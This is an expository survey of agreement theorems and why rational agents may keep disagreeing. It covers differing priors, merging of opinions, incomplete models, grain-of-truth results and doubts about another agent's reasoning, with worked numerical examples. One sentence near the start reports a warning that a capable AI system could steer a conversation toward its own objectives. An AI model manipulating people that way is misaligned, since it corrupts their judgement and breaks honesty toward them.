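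When evidence cannot be pooled, as with a doctor's impression of a patient, each party can sort past cases by the agreed number and test whether its own evidence still predicts the outcome within each group. If it does, the parties should have kept talking or made better use of what they heard. If neither party's evidence does, the weak-learning argument rules out any large improvement from adding a function of A's evidence to a function of B's, but a pattern that neither party can detect alone, even partly, could still improve the prediction.

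The designer should also confirm that the agents responded to one another, because their first answers may match by coincidence. Two agents might both start at 0.8, for example, but both move to 0.94 if they talked. The theorems assume honest reports, too. Collina and colleagues warn that a capable AI system could steer a conversation towards its own objectives. A person's agreement with it would then reflect its influence rather than their combined evidence.

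## Agents with different priors or different models of the world

Two agents with different priors can exchange reports until each has all of the other's evidence and still disagree. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. In this form, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence.

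The strength is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event happens than if it does not.

Suppose A starts with odds of 1:1 and B with odds of 1:9. Each makes one observation of strength 3, and the observations are independent given the outcome. A's odds become 3:1, so A reports 0.75. B's become 3:9, so B reports 0.25. Each knows the other's prior, so each can work out from the other's report that the other's evidence had strength 3. Each then multiplies its own odds by 3, which gives A odds of 9:1 and B odds of 9:9. They now report 0.90 and 0.50. Each could have predicted the other's new number, so neither learns anything from further reports. Mailath and Samuelson (2020), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, mention a model of deliberation by Sethi and Yildiz in which agents with different priors also stop updating after the first round.

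More evidence of the same strength, shared by both, eventually brings their probabilities together.

| Shared observations | A's probability | B's probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.900 | 0.088 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.011 |

A's odds are nine times B's in every row. The gap between the probabilities grows at first and shrinks only when the evidence is strong enough to push both close to 1. Talking only lets the agents pool the evidence they already have, so if they have two observations between them, they will stay at 0.90 and 0.50.

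In the example, the agents know each other's priors and agree on how strong each observation is. If A did not know B's prior, B's report of 0.25 could mean that B started at 1:9 and saw favourable evidence, or that B started at 1:1 and saw unfavourable evidence. A would not know whether to raise or lower its own estimate.

### Should rational agents share a prior?

Economists usually assume a common prior. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, quotes Aumann's 1987 remark that common priors are "explicit or implicit in the vast majority" of the literature on agents with different information. Aumann defended the assumption with Harsanyi's argument, described in the first section, that only different information can justify different beliefs.

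Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that assuming a common prior makes little sense when there was never a time before the agents had their separate information. Hellman describes the same difficulty for people, who receive different sensory data from birth and interpret it in different ways. If people were never all in the same state of information, the prior is a modelling device, and it is unclear why everyone should have the same one.

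Morris (1995) asked why economists let people differ in their utilities but not in their probabilities, when Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. He thought perhaps the most compelling argument against assuming common priors was that apparently rational people disagree in public all the time. Defenders of the assumption often reply that without it a model can be made to produce almost any result.

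Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argued for common priors from a different starting point, the agents' beliefs about where their priors came from. Suppose two astronomers have the same data, but one gives a finite universe a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.3. They attribute the difference to their priors. Hanson imagines that each astronomer also has a *pre-prior*, a set of beliefs from before nature had assigned anyone a prior. The pre-prior covers both the universe and which priors people will get. He then requires each astronomer to be *pre-rational*:

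q(E | the priors that nature assigned) = p(E),

where q is the astronomer's pre-prior and p is the prior that nature assigned to that astronomer. In other words, an agent's prior should be what it would get by learning which priors everyone had received and conditionalizing on that.

Suppose nature had swapped the two priors. By the same condition, the first astronomer's pre-prior must give a finite universe 0.7 under the actual assignment and 0.3 under the swapped one. So he must believe that a finite universe is more likely when he has the higher prior than when his colleague does. That is hard to believe if the priors came from a genetic tendency towards optimism or pessimism, because inherited genes don't depend on the size of the universe. If the astronomers accept that a swap would be no evidence about the universe, pre-rationality requires them to have the same prior for a finite universe.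 They can keep different priors only if each thinks his own came from a process that tracked the truth better.

The argument concerns only the consistency of one agent's beliefs, so it does not assume that the agents share a pre-prior. It would apply equally to two programs whose priors differ only because they were trained with different random seeds. The argument's weak point is pre-rationality. The essay *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls the argument "not clearly right". An agent can judge the process that made it only by using the beliefs that process gave it, and Bayes' rule alone does not require the agent to treat its own creation as evidence. Hanson's argument also doesn't determine which prior the agents should share.

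### Nearly common priors

Agents with different priors can disagree only to a limited extent, and a result from the 1990s makes it possible to measure that extent. Morris, Samet and Yossi Feinberg proved the converse of the no-betting result from the first section. If no bet exists from which every agent expects to gain in every state, then some common prior could have produced all the agents' posteriors. We can therefore tell from the agents' present beliefs whether they could have started from a common prior.

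Samet found another test for a common prior, which Hellman explains with two economists, Adam and Eve, who estimate the return on IBM shares. One series starts with Adam's estimate, followed by what Eve expects that estimate to be, then what Adam expects Eve's expectation to be, and so on. A second series starts with Eve's estimate. A common prior could have produced their beliefs if and only if both series approach the same number for every quantity they might estimate.

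Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* gives an example in which agents with different priors behave as if they had a common one. There are eight states. A's prior gives 1/9 to each of the first six and 1/6 to each of the last two. B's gives 1/16 to each of the first four and 3/16 to each of the last four. A's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}, and B's are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. Before the agents receive evidence, they disagree: A gives the event {1, 2, 3, 4} probability 4/9, and B gives it 1/4. But each agent's prior gives equal probability to the states within each of its cells, so its posterior is the same as if it had started with 1/8 for each state. Once the agents have their evidence, Aumann's theorem applies, and they will reach agreement if they exchange reports.

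Hellman measures two agents' distance from a common prior by finding the closest pair of priors that could have produced their posteriors. The *prior distance* δ is the largest difference between the probabilities these two priors give to the same event. It is zero in the eight-state example.

**Theorem (Hellman).** If it is common knowledge that A's posterior for E is a and B's is b, then a and b differ by at most δ.

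The averaging lemma gives a short proof. Let M be the smallest set that is common knowledge, and measure δ over M. A's posterior is a in every cell of M, so every prior that could have produced A's posteriors gives E probability a within M. Similarly, every prior that could have produced B's posteriors gives E probability b within M. The distance between any two such priors is therefore at least the difference between a and b.

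Hellman proves a similar limit for bets. Two agents can never have common knowledge that both expect to gain more than δ times the largest amount at stake. If δ is one in a billion, a bet from which both expect to gain at least three cents must have at least $30 million at stake in some state.

Hellman also proves that δ never increases when agents learn more. This result concerns the whole set of states, which a public observation splits into parts. The prior distance within one part can be larger than it was for the whole, so the result is consistent with the table above, where the first shared observation raises the gap from 0.4 to 0.5. Had the observation been unfavourable, with a strength of 1/3, the gap would have fallen to about 0.21. A limit on an actual disagreement therefore has to use the prior distance within the part that the agents know they are in.

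### When forecasts merge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that unlimited shared evidence can bring agents with different priors to agree. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* contrasts their result with Aumann's, which concerns agents with the same prior and different evidence.

Suppose two agents with different priors observe the same endless stream of data. The theorem requires that they assign probability zero to the same events. Both agents are then certain that their forecasts will *merge*, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities across all future events, including events about the whole rest of the stream, shrinks to zero.

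The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two agents assigned to the data so far. Under the condition, this ratio converges to a positive, finite limit. Once the ratio is close to its limit, future data will hardly change it, so the agents must assign almost the same probabilities to future data.

Agents can agree about the next observation long before they agree about the process that produces it. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic and an optimist who watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At first, the sceptic gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.11, and the optimist gives it 0.89. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but they still differ by 0.23 on some event about the distant future, such as whether the long-run share of heads will be above a certain value. By QuantEcon's approximation, that difference would take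 about 340,000 tosses to fall to 0.01.

Suppose instead that one agent is certain the coin lands heads 60% of the time and the other is certain it lands heads 70% of the time. Both consider every finite run of tosses possible, but each rules out the long-run share of heads that the other expects. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and their probabilities of heads differ by 0.1 on every toss forever.

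In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Lehrer and Smorodinsky study a weaker kind of merging that can occur even without the condition. It concerns only events in the near future and allows exceptions that become rare over time. For example, one agent may know that the coin's bias is exactly 0.65 while another spreads its prior smoothly over every possible bias. The first agent gives probability one to a long-run share of exactly 0.65 and the second gives it probability zero, but their forecasts for the next toss still converge.

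### Agents that are unsure how to read the evidence

Agents whose opinions merge come to agree about what they will observe, but that may not settle the question they care about. Economists may agree on what future studies of a policy will find and still disagree about whether the policy works. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even slight uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence can make such a disagreement last forever.

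In their main example, the truth is either A or B, and two agents see an endless public series of signals, each of which is a or b. If both know that signals are correct 70% of the time, they will learn the truth, because about 70% of the signals will be a if the truth is A and about 30% if it is B.

Now suppose the agents are slightly unsure how accurate the signals are. The first is 99% sure that the signals are correct between 69.75% and 70.25% of the time, and the second is 99% sure that they are correct between 70.75% and 71.25% of the time. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the signals carry no information about the truth and that the signal a could appear with any frequency. The first agent starts with a probability of 1/3 for A, and the second with 2/3.

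If 70% of the signals are *a*, the first agent sees the share it expected under A, and its probability for A rises to about 0.9999. The second agent gave that share almost no chance under either A or B, so it concludes that the signals are uninformative and stays at 2/3. If 71% of the signals are *a*, the second agent becomes nearly certain of A and the first stays at 1/3. If the share is 50%, both keep their priors. Whatever the share, the agents end up at least about 1/3 apart.

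More data cannot help, because an endless series of signals reveals only one thing of use, the long-run share of a signals. An agent's final odds are

final odds for A = prior odds for A × f_A(share) / f_B(share),

where f_A and f_B are the densities the agent gave in advance to that share if the truth was A or B. The agents know the share exactly and agree about future signals, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires. They still disagree about what the share implies. Each agent is also nearly certain beforehand that it will learn the truth itself and that the other will not.

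Even arbitrarily small uncertainty about the signals' accuracy can sustain disagreement. For every model in which agents know the accuracy exactly, Acemoglu and colleagues construct models arbitrarily close to it in which disagreement stays above a fixed level. Acemoglu and colleagues also examine smoother beliefs, because the sharp intervals in the example are artificial. With smoother beliefs, whether disagreement persists depends on how quickly an agent's probabilities fall as the signals' accuracy moves away from the expected value. Disagreement can persist if they fall slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but it disappears as the uncertainty does if they fall as quickly as in a normal distribution.

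Acemoglu and colleagues argue that an agent may not always know which hypothesis a signal supports. They give the example of inspectors who find nuclear residue in a country. Residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but residue at every site would suggest that the instruments were faulty.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the uncertainty is small, the agents' beliefs become close and stay close for a long time before they separate. In the example, telling 70% from 71% takes thousands of signals, and until then both agents treat the signals as informative. A record of cases where the truth eventually came out, like those the calibration results rely on, would also prevent the disagreement, because it would show how often each signal occurs under A and under B.

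### Incomplete models and limited memory

Mailath and Samuelson study agents that disagree because their models of the world leave out different variables. For example, one analyst might forecast a share price from the company's debts and profits, and another from price charts. Within its own model, each agent's beliefs are correct, as if it had learned them from an unlimited record of past cases. The agents therefore have a common prior over whatever their models share, so the theory can explain less than one that allows arbitrary differences in priors.

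One of their examples has two independent variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A sees and models only the first, and B sees and models only the second.

| First and second variable | A's report | B's report | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1/2 | 9/16 | 7/8 |
| 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 1 and 0 | 9/16 | 9/16 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 1 | 9/16 | 1/2 | 7/8 |

B's report reveals the second variable, but A ignores the report because A's model contains only the first. B ignores A's report for the same reason, so neither agent changes its probability. In every row, the correct probability lies outside the range between the two reports, so no average of them could recover it. Bayesians with the full model would both reach the correct probability after one exchange.

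Both agents are calibrated in the ordinary sense, but they are not conversation calibrated. Each row has a different pair of reports, so each agent could find its mistake by sorting past cases by both reports. The agents never do this, because they don't question their models. Mailath and Samuelson consider this realistic, because there are always more variables than anyone could include, and with limited data an agent can attribute a surprise to some factor it has not measured. They cite a study by Giacomini, Skreta and Turén of 75 professional forecasters of US inflation, who appeared to update like Bayesians but with different models, and who kept their models despite disagreeing.

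The correct probability can fall outside the range of the agents' beliefs under quite general conditions. Suppose finitely many variables together determine whether the event happens, none of them is superfluous, and every combination of their values is possible. If each variable is in exactly one agent's model, and the agents together observe every variable, there are always cases in which the correct probability is more extreme than any agent's belief.

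Giving one agent more evidence can even make the other correct less often. In another example, A's model has three variables and A sees the first. B initially sees the second, and A can work out its value from B's report. When B also sees the third, its report depends only on the third, so A can no longer work out the second. A had the correct probability in four of the eight combinations of values before B saw the third variable, and in none afterwards.

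Agents with different models can still end up with similar beliefs. Mailath and Samuelson prove that this happens with high probability if the agents' predictions would be strongly correlated once each knew every variable in its model. It also happens if their models have a large enough part in common. The agents can have different evidence, as long as they interpret evidence in much the same way.

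Limited memory can have a similar effect even when agents have the same prior and know exactly what each signal means. In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung (2026) considers an agent with only M memory states that must identify which of N possibilities is true. Each state comes with a guess, and each new signal moves the agent from one state to another. The agent chooses in advance which guess goes with each state and how signals move it between states, to do as well as possible in the long run.

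If M is very large compared with N, the agent almost always makes the same guess as a Bayesian, so any two such agents eventually agree. If M is not much larger than N, the best rule may be to ignore some possibilities and use the memory states to distinguish the rest. Two agents that ignore different possibilities can disagree with certainty even after seeing the same endless series of signals. For example, if two teammates each ignore the possibility that their own ability is low, each will blame the other for bad results. Leung also shows that two agents with the same prior can disagree in the long run only because one has more memory than the other.

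### When the thing to predict is another learner

Predicting another agent is harder than predicting a coin when the other agent is also trying to predict you. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this problem in 1993 for games that the same players repeat forever. Each player has a prior over the strategies the others might be using, updates it as they play, and chooses the best reply to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior gives the others' actual strategies a positive probability, a condition called a *grain of truth*, the players' forecasts become accurate and their play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

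Like the condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, this condition requires that each player not rule out what will actually happen. The conclusion concerns predicting behaviour and reaching equilibrium, and does not imply that players will agree about a hidden fact. For example, two players who always defect may predict each other perfectly but never agree on what would have happened if one of them had cooperated.

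*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) illustrates the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so the priors contain a grain of truth. The players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

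This no longer holds if even one strategy, tit for tat, is added to the list. A player using tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against an opponent who might be playing tit for tat, it can be worth cooperating again after the opponent defects, but no strategy on the list does that. The best reply is then not on the list, so two players who choose best replies each use a strategy the other considered impossible.

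A *universal predictor* considers every computable hypothesis, usually giving simpler ones more weight, so its list includes every computable strategy. But no computable predictor can learn to predict every computable opponent, because an opponent could run the predictor's program and always do the opposite of what it rated most likely. A universal predictor is therefore not computable. If two players both use one, each wrongly assumes that the other is computable.

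*Reflective oracles* solve this problem. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This lets it handle a program that asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers with a fair coin toss, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the random answer is allowed.

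With access to such an oracle, players can consider a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* also covers players who don't know the rules of the game. If these players always choose the best reply, they may avoid an action that seems dangerous and never find out that it was safe. Players who use *Thompson sampling* instead pick one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act for a while as if it were true, which makes them explore enough to approach an equilibrium.

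*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends this work and corrects its treatment of Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It proves that when the players know the game, ordinary Bayesian players approach an equilibrium without Thompson sampling. The players' strategies are *limit-computable*, which means a program can approximate them ever more closely, but nobody can tell how close it is at any given time. The results therefore don't guarantee how well a real program would do after a fixed amount of computation.

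In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) consider agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. Such an agent's beliefs about itself affect its beliefs about similar agents. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. The usual analysis treats the copy's move as fixed, so defecting always yields 1/4 more reward. But an agent that expects its copy to make the same move expects a reward of 3/4 from cooperating and 1/4 from defecting, so it cooperates.

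Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct universal agents of this kind whose priors contain a grain of truth. They prove that these agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's behaviour is nearly the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always defects never finds out whether its copy would have cooperated if the agent had cooperated.

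## Doubting how the other agent reasons

Two agents with the same prior can also keep disagreeing because one doubts that the other reasons correctly, even if that doubt is mistaken. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* gives an example in which both agents have updated correctly from a shared prior, yet it is common knowledge that one assigns a claim probability 1/3 and the other 1/2.

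### Arnheim and Diotima

There are six equally likely states, the event is {1, 6}, and the true state is 1. Arnheim's cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Each cell contains one state of the event, and he always conditionalizes, so his posterior for the event is 1/3 in every state.

Diotima's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. In {1, 2} she conditionalizes and gets a posterior of 1/2 for the event. In {3, 4, 5, 6} the correct posterior would be 1/4, but she would give state 6 a probability of 1/2 and the other three states 1/6 each, so her posterior would again be 1/2.

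Since the true state is 1, Diotima has not made this mistake. But Arnheim cannot rule out state 3, so he assigns a probability of 1/3 to her having updated wrongly. If she were certain to update correctly, she would report 1/4 in state 3, and her report of 1/2 would let him rule that state out and move to 1/2. As things are, she would report 1/2 in every state, so he learns nothing from hearing it. Diotima knows that Arnheim is considering state 3 and why he does not move, but repeating her number will not change his estimate.

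Aumann's proof breaks at the averaging lemma. The smallest set that is common knowledge, M, contains all six states. For Arnheim the lemma correctly gives P(E | M) = 1/3. For Diotima, the proof would go from "her posterior is 1/2 throughout M" to "P(E | M) = 1/2". But the lemma averages conditional probabilities, and in her larger cell 1/2 is not the conditional probability. The correct average over her cells is

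(1/3)(1/2) + (2/3)(1/4) = 1/3,

the same as Arnheim's.

The example relies on the coincidence that Diotima's mistaken update produces exactly the same number as her correct one. If she would report any other number in state 3, her report of 1/2 would rule out that state. Lederman grants that such finite examples feel artificial, and points out that people are usually unsure over a range of probabilities.

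### Four assumptions and their counterexamples

Aumann's proof requires a common prior and commonly known posteriors. Lederman identifies four further assumptions that must be common knowledge, not just true, and gives at least one counterexample for each.

| What must be common knowledge | Agents and their posteriors | Where the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| Which prior they share | Evens 1/2, Odds 1/3 | One agent would use different priors in different cells |
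| That both conditionalize | Arnheim 1/3, Diotima 1/2 | A posterior is not the conditional probability in every cell |
| That both know what they know | Clarisse 1/2, Walter 5/8 | One agent's sets of possible states overlap |
| That both learn only truths | Yes 0, Maybe 1/2 | One agent's sets of possible states leave out part of M |

Two agents, Evens and Odds, consider six states and the event {2, 4, 6}. Evens has a uniform prior and learns which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the true state, so her posterior is always 1/2. Odds learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. In states 1 to 3 he has the same uniform prior as Evens, and his posterior is 1/3. In states 4 to 6 his prior gives 4/9 to state 5 and 1/9 to each of the others, so his posterior is also 1/3. If the true state is 1, the agents share a prior, but this is not common knowledge. In another example,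 it is common knowledge that the agents share a prior but not which prior it is, and they still disagree, with posteriors of 2/3 and 1/2.

A die roll selects one of six rectangles, with the following sizes in centimetres: 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10 and 11.5 × 11. The 10.5 × 10.5 and 11 × 10.5 rectangles are the middle ones, and the other four are extreme. Clarisse sees the selected rectangle from a distance and cannot detect differences of less than 0.6 cm in height or width. If it is 10 × 10, she thinks it might also be 10.5 × 10.5. If it is 10.5 × 10.5, she thinks it might also be 10 × 10, 10 × 11 or 11 × 10.5. Whichever rectangle she sees, exactly half of those she considers possible are extreme. Walter sees nothing but knows that four of the six are extreme. It is therefore common knowledge that she gives a probability of 1/2 that the rectangle is extreme and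 he gives 2/3. The lemma fails because the sets of rectangles that Clarisse considers possible overlap. Each middle rectangle is in four of these sets and each extreme one is in only two, so an average over the sets gives the middle ones too much weight.

Lederman's full version adds two faces to the die, which brings Walter's probability to 5/8. If the die lands on either of these faces, a card tells Clarisse that the rectangle is 10 × 10 or 10.5 × 10.5. When she gets a card, she knows what she knows, but Walter is unsure whether she does, and that is enough for them to disagree.

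The first section mentioned Geanakoplos's attempt to weaken this assumption. Lederman's *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* shows that Geanakoplos's theorem is false as stated. The counterexample has five equally likely states. B cannot tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart. A considers {1, 2} possible in states 1 and 2, and {2, 3} possible in state 3. In states 1, 2 and 3, A's posterior for the event {2} is therefore 1/2, while B's is 1/3. States 4 and 5 are included only so that A meets Geanakoplos's condition. The paper proposes a different condition, *local balancedness*, which restores the theorem and also covers some agents whose evidence may be false.

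Two agents, Yes and Maybe, face two equally likely states, α and β. Yes is certain of β whichever state is true, while Maybe has no evidence. If β is true, neither agent believes anything false. But Yes gives α a probability of 0, while Maybe gives it 1/2 because it thinks Yes might be mistaken. Lederman considers this perhaps the most intuitive of his cases, because people very often think that others might be wrong. Shi and Naumov (2024), in *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*, use the term "doxastic agents" for agents who exist only in another's beliefs, like the mistaken Yes that Maybe imagines, and use them to analyse games.

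### Lederman's defence of uniqueness

Lederman uses the examples to defend the *Uniqueness Thesis*, which holds that a given body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude to any proposition. In its Bayesian form, the thesis implies that all fully rational agents have the same prior. Opponents can use Aumann's theorem to argue that the thesis is false. Scientists who have debated for decades and jurors at the end of a long trial know each other's opinions and still disagree. According to this argument, if they are rational, they must have different priors. Morris used the same reasoning against common priors in economics.

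Lederman replies that this conclusion doesn't follow without the four extra assumptions. Arnheim and Diotima meet the thesis's own standard of rationality, since they share a prior and have both conditionalized on true evidence, but they still disagree.

An opponent could require common knowledge that everyone is rational. That would exclude Arnheim and Diotima, since Arnheim doubts this. Lederman argues that the requirement would not restore the theorem in general. Rational agents may not know which prior is the rational one, for example if it depends on physical laws they have yet to discover. They may be unsure whether people always know what they know. And on Savage's account of rationality, a rational agent can be certain of something false.

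The reply shows that people with the same priors can disagree publicly, but not that doubts of these kinds explain why real scientists or jurors disagree. Lederman also sets aside two other explanations, that the scientists are irrational and that they lack common knowledge of each other's opinions, although he finds the second promising.

### The size of the gap that a doubt leaves

A more ordinary doubt is that the other agent isn't listening. This requires no coincidence like Diotima's, because an agent that ignores what it hears will repeat itself. We can use the nine-state dialogue from the second section to quantify this doubt, though the calculation is an illustration, not a published result.

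A's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and B's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The event is {3, 4} and the true state is 1. A has reported 1/3, then B 1/2, then A 1/3 again. Suppose B believes that, whatever the state, A takes B's reports into account with probability q.

B is considering states 1 to 4. In states 1, 2 and 3, A would repeat 1/3 whether or not it was listening. In state 4, a listening A would have used B's report to rule out states 5 and 6, and would now report 1. An A that was not listening would repeat 1/3. So A's second 1/3 had probability 1 in each of the first three states and 1 − q in state 4. B's new probability for {3, 4} is

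(1 + (1 − q)) / (3 + (1 − q)) = (2 − q) / (4 − q).

| q | B's probability | Distance from A's 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.167 |
| 1/2 | 3/7 | 0.095 |
| 0.9 | 0.355 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

If q = 1, B moves all the way to 1/3, as in the original dialogue. If q = 0, B learns nothing from the repetition. B is then in the same position as an agent that assumes the other is at level 0 in the models of limited reasoning covered in the next section.

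If A is listening, B's doubt is mistaken, but the exchange slightly strengthens it. An agent that ignores what it hears is a little more likely to repeat its number, so when A repeats its number, B's confidence that A is listening falls from q to 3q/(4 − q). If q is 1/2, it falls to 3/7.

Repeating their reports does not bring A and B to agreement. B still considers states 1 to 4 possible. A may or may not be listening in states 1 to 3, and is not listening in state 4. A would report 1/3 again in all of these cases, so B learns nothing from the third report of 1/3 or any later one. A learns nothing from B's reports either, because B has the same evidence in every state that A considers possible. With q = 1/2, A can keep reporting 1/3 and B can keep reporting 3/7 forever.

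A different message would end the disagreement at once. A could say that the state is 1, 2 or 3, or B could ask whether A has ruled out state 4. The answer depends only on A's own evidence, so B has to trust that A is honest, but not that A has used B's reports correctly. Merely confirming that B's report arrived would be less useful, since A could still have ignored it.

B could also learn from experience whether A listens, if A either always listens or never does. In states 4, 5 and 6, a listening A changes its number as soon as it hears B's first report, to 1 in state 4 and to 0 in states 5 and 6. An A that ignores B never does this. These states come up a third of the time, so the chance that a listening A goes through ten independent cases without making such a change is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%.

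### When a small doubt grows

In the table, a doubt of 10% leaves a gap of only 0.022. Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that, in general, a small chance of dishonesty, mishearing or confusion can justify only a proportionately small disagreement. An agent's estimate is an average of what it would believe if the doubt were justified and what it would believe if it were not, weighted by how likely it thinks each is, so a small doubt can move the estimate only a little.

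That is correct for the weight the agent gives the doubt after hearing the other's report, which may be much larger than the weight it gave beforehand. Suppose B thinks there is a 1% chance that A is faulty. A then makes a report that a faulty agent would make one time in ten and a sound one only one time in a thousand. The probability that A is faulty is now

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.5.

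B can now reasonably give A's report far less weight. If B's probabilities are right, B will hear a report like this in only about 0.2% of conversations, so small initial doubts should rarely produce large disagreements. But when one occurs, a small initial doubt may explain it. The 1% suspicion that signals were uninformative had the same effect in Acemoglu and colleagues' example.

### Hanson's result on average error

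In his doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, Hanson argued that any disagreement that combines different evidence with different mistakes in reasoning implies another disagreement to which the agents' evidence is irrelevant. His agents are Bayesian wannabes, which try to be Bayesians but lack the computing power. They have a common prior, and each one's estimate of a quantity equals the correct Bayesian estimate plus an error that can vary in any way from cell to cell.

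The core of the argument is an equation. Let S be the set of states in which the two agents agree that A's estimate is higher than B's by at least g. In the simplest case, both can always tell whether the true state is in S, so S consists of whole cells of each agent. By the reasoning behind the averaging lemma, the correct Bayesian estimates for A and for B then have the same average over S. Any average difference between the actual estimates must therefore come from the errors:

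A's average error − B's average error = average gap over S ≥ g.

Hanson then adds conditions on how the agents see themselves and each other.

- Each agent is *self-respecting*, meaning that it estimates its own average error over S to be about zero. An agent that thought it was 0.1 too high on average could subtract 0.1.
- At least one agent, here B, is *savvy*, meaning that it keeps its estimates of the two average errors consistent with the equation.
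- B also considers both agents accurate at recognising when they are in S.
- Both agents nearly agree that these conditions hold, and both are aware of what follows from them.

B estimates its own average error as zero, so it must estimate A's as at least g. A estimates its own average error as zero, so they disagree about A's average error by at least g. That average is the same in every state, so evidence about which state is true is irrelevant to it. Hanson compares the situation to two people who value a gold coin from the same measurements but use different approximations of π.

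The full theorem has eight parameters that allow its conditions to hold only approximately, but it proves nothing if the approximation is too loose for the size of the disagreement. The published version, *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), states that the disagreement about average error is similar in size to the original disagreement and holds in a stronger sense, because the agents also agree that one agent's estimate of that error would be the same in every state.

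Arnheim makes no errors. Diotima's error is 0 in states 1 and 2 and 1/4 in the other four, so her average error is 1/6, which equals the gap between 1/2 and 1/3. The equation holds, but the two agree about her average error, because both know how she would update in every state. The condition that fails is self-respect, and Diotima has a good reason for violating it. She knows that the state is 1 or 2 and that she makes no error there, so subtracting her average error from her report would change it from a correct 1/2 to an incorrect 1/3.

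Hanson's argument for self-respect assumes that an agent cannot tell in which of the relevant states it makes mistakes. This is plausible for mistakes the agent cannot detect, but less plausible for a doctor who knows she reads X-rays well and scans badly. She can admit that she is biased on average and still stand by her reading of a particular X-ray.

The claim that disagreements are "not about information" also needs qualifying. An ideal reasoner could calculate A's average error from the prior and a full description of how A thinks, but real agents would have to estimate it from records of past cases. Those records are information in the ordinary sense, and the two agents may have seen different ones. Hanson left open whether it can be rational to agree to disagree about a calculation. Still, the result implies that agents who meet his conditions should compare how accurate each has been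 once they have agreed that they disagree, because more evidence about the case itself would not change their disagreement about average error.

### Doubts that favour the doubter

In Hanson's result, at least one agent must think the other is biased. Cowen and Hanson argue that people usually think this without good grounds. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Random influences, such as mood or how someone first heard of a topic, give people different opinions. If each person also believes they reason better than others, the differences will persist.

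Suppose John has a prior that he reasons better than Mary, and Mary has a prior that she reasons better than John. Each also accepts that they would have thought the opposite had they been the other person. Cowen and Hanson object that such priors violate *indexical independence*. Facts about John and Mary, such as their training and experience, may help to predict which of them is right, but once these facts are known, the further information "I am John" should not change the prediction.

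Cowen and Hanson ask whether disagreements are *honest*, without claiming to settle which differences in priors are rational. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people break standards of rationality that they apply to others. People often complain about others' self-serving opinions, such as those of a judge with an interest in the case. Cowen and Hanson infer that most people disapprove of self-favouring priors but have them anyway, and they tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest. They add that self-deception usually hides this from the people who disagree.

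The surveys are good evidence that many people overrate themselves, but they don't show who is doing so in a particular dispute. The argument also moves only informally from everyday complaints to a general standard that everyone must treat their own reasoning like anyone else's. People may object to the judge because he stands to gain, without holding that standard.

### Real differences in competence

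Some agents reason or observe better than others, which justifies giving their judgments more weight. In Cowen and Hanson's example, John and Mary both see a car speed away. If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is short-sighted, Mary can give her own impression more weight, but John should also give hers more weight. If they don't know whose eyesight is better, they should pool what they know about that too. An agent is therefore justified in discounting the other's judgment only if both would accept the discount.

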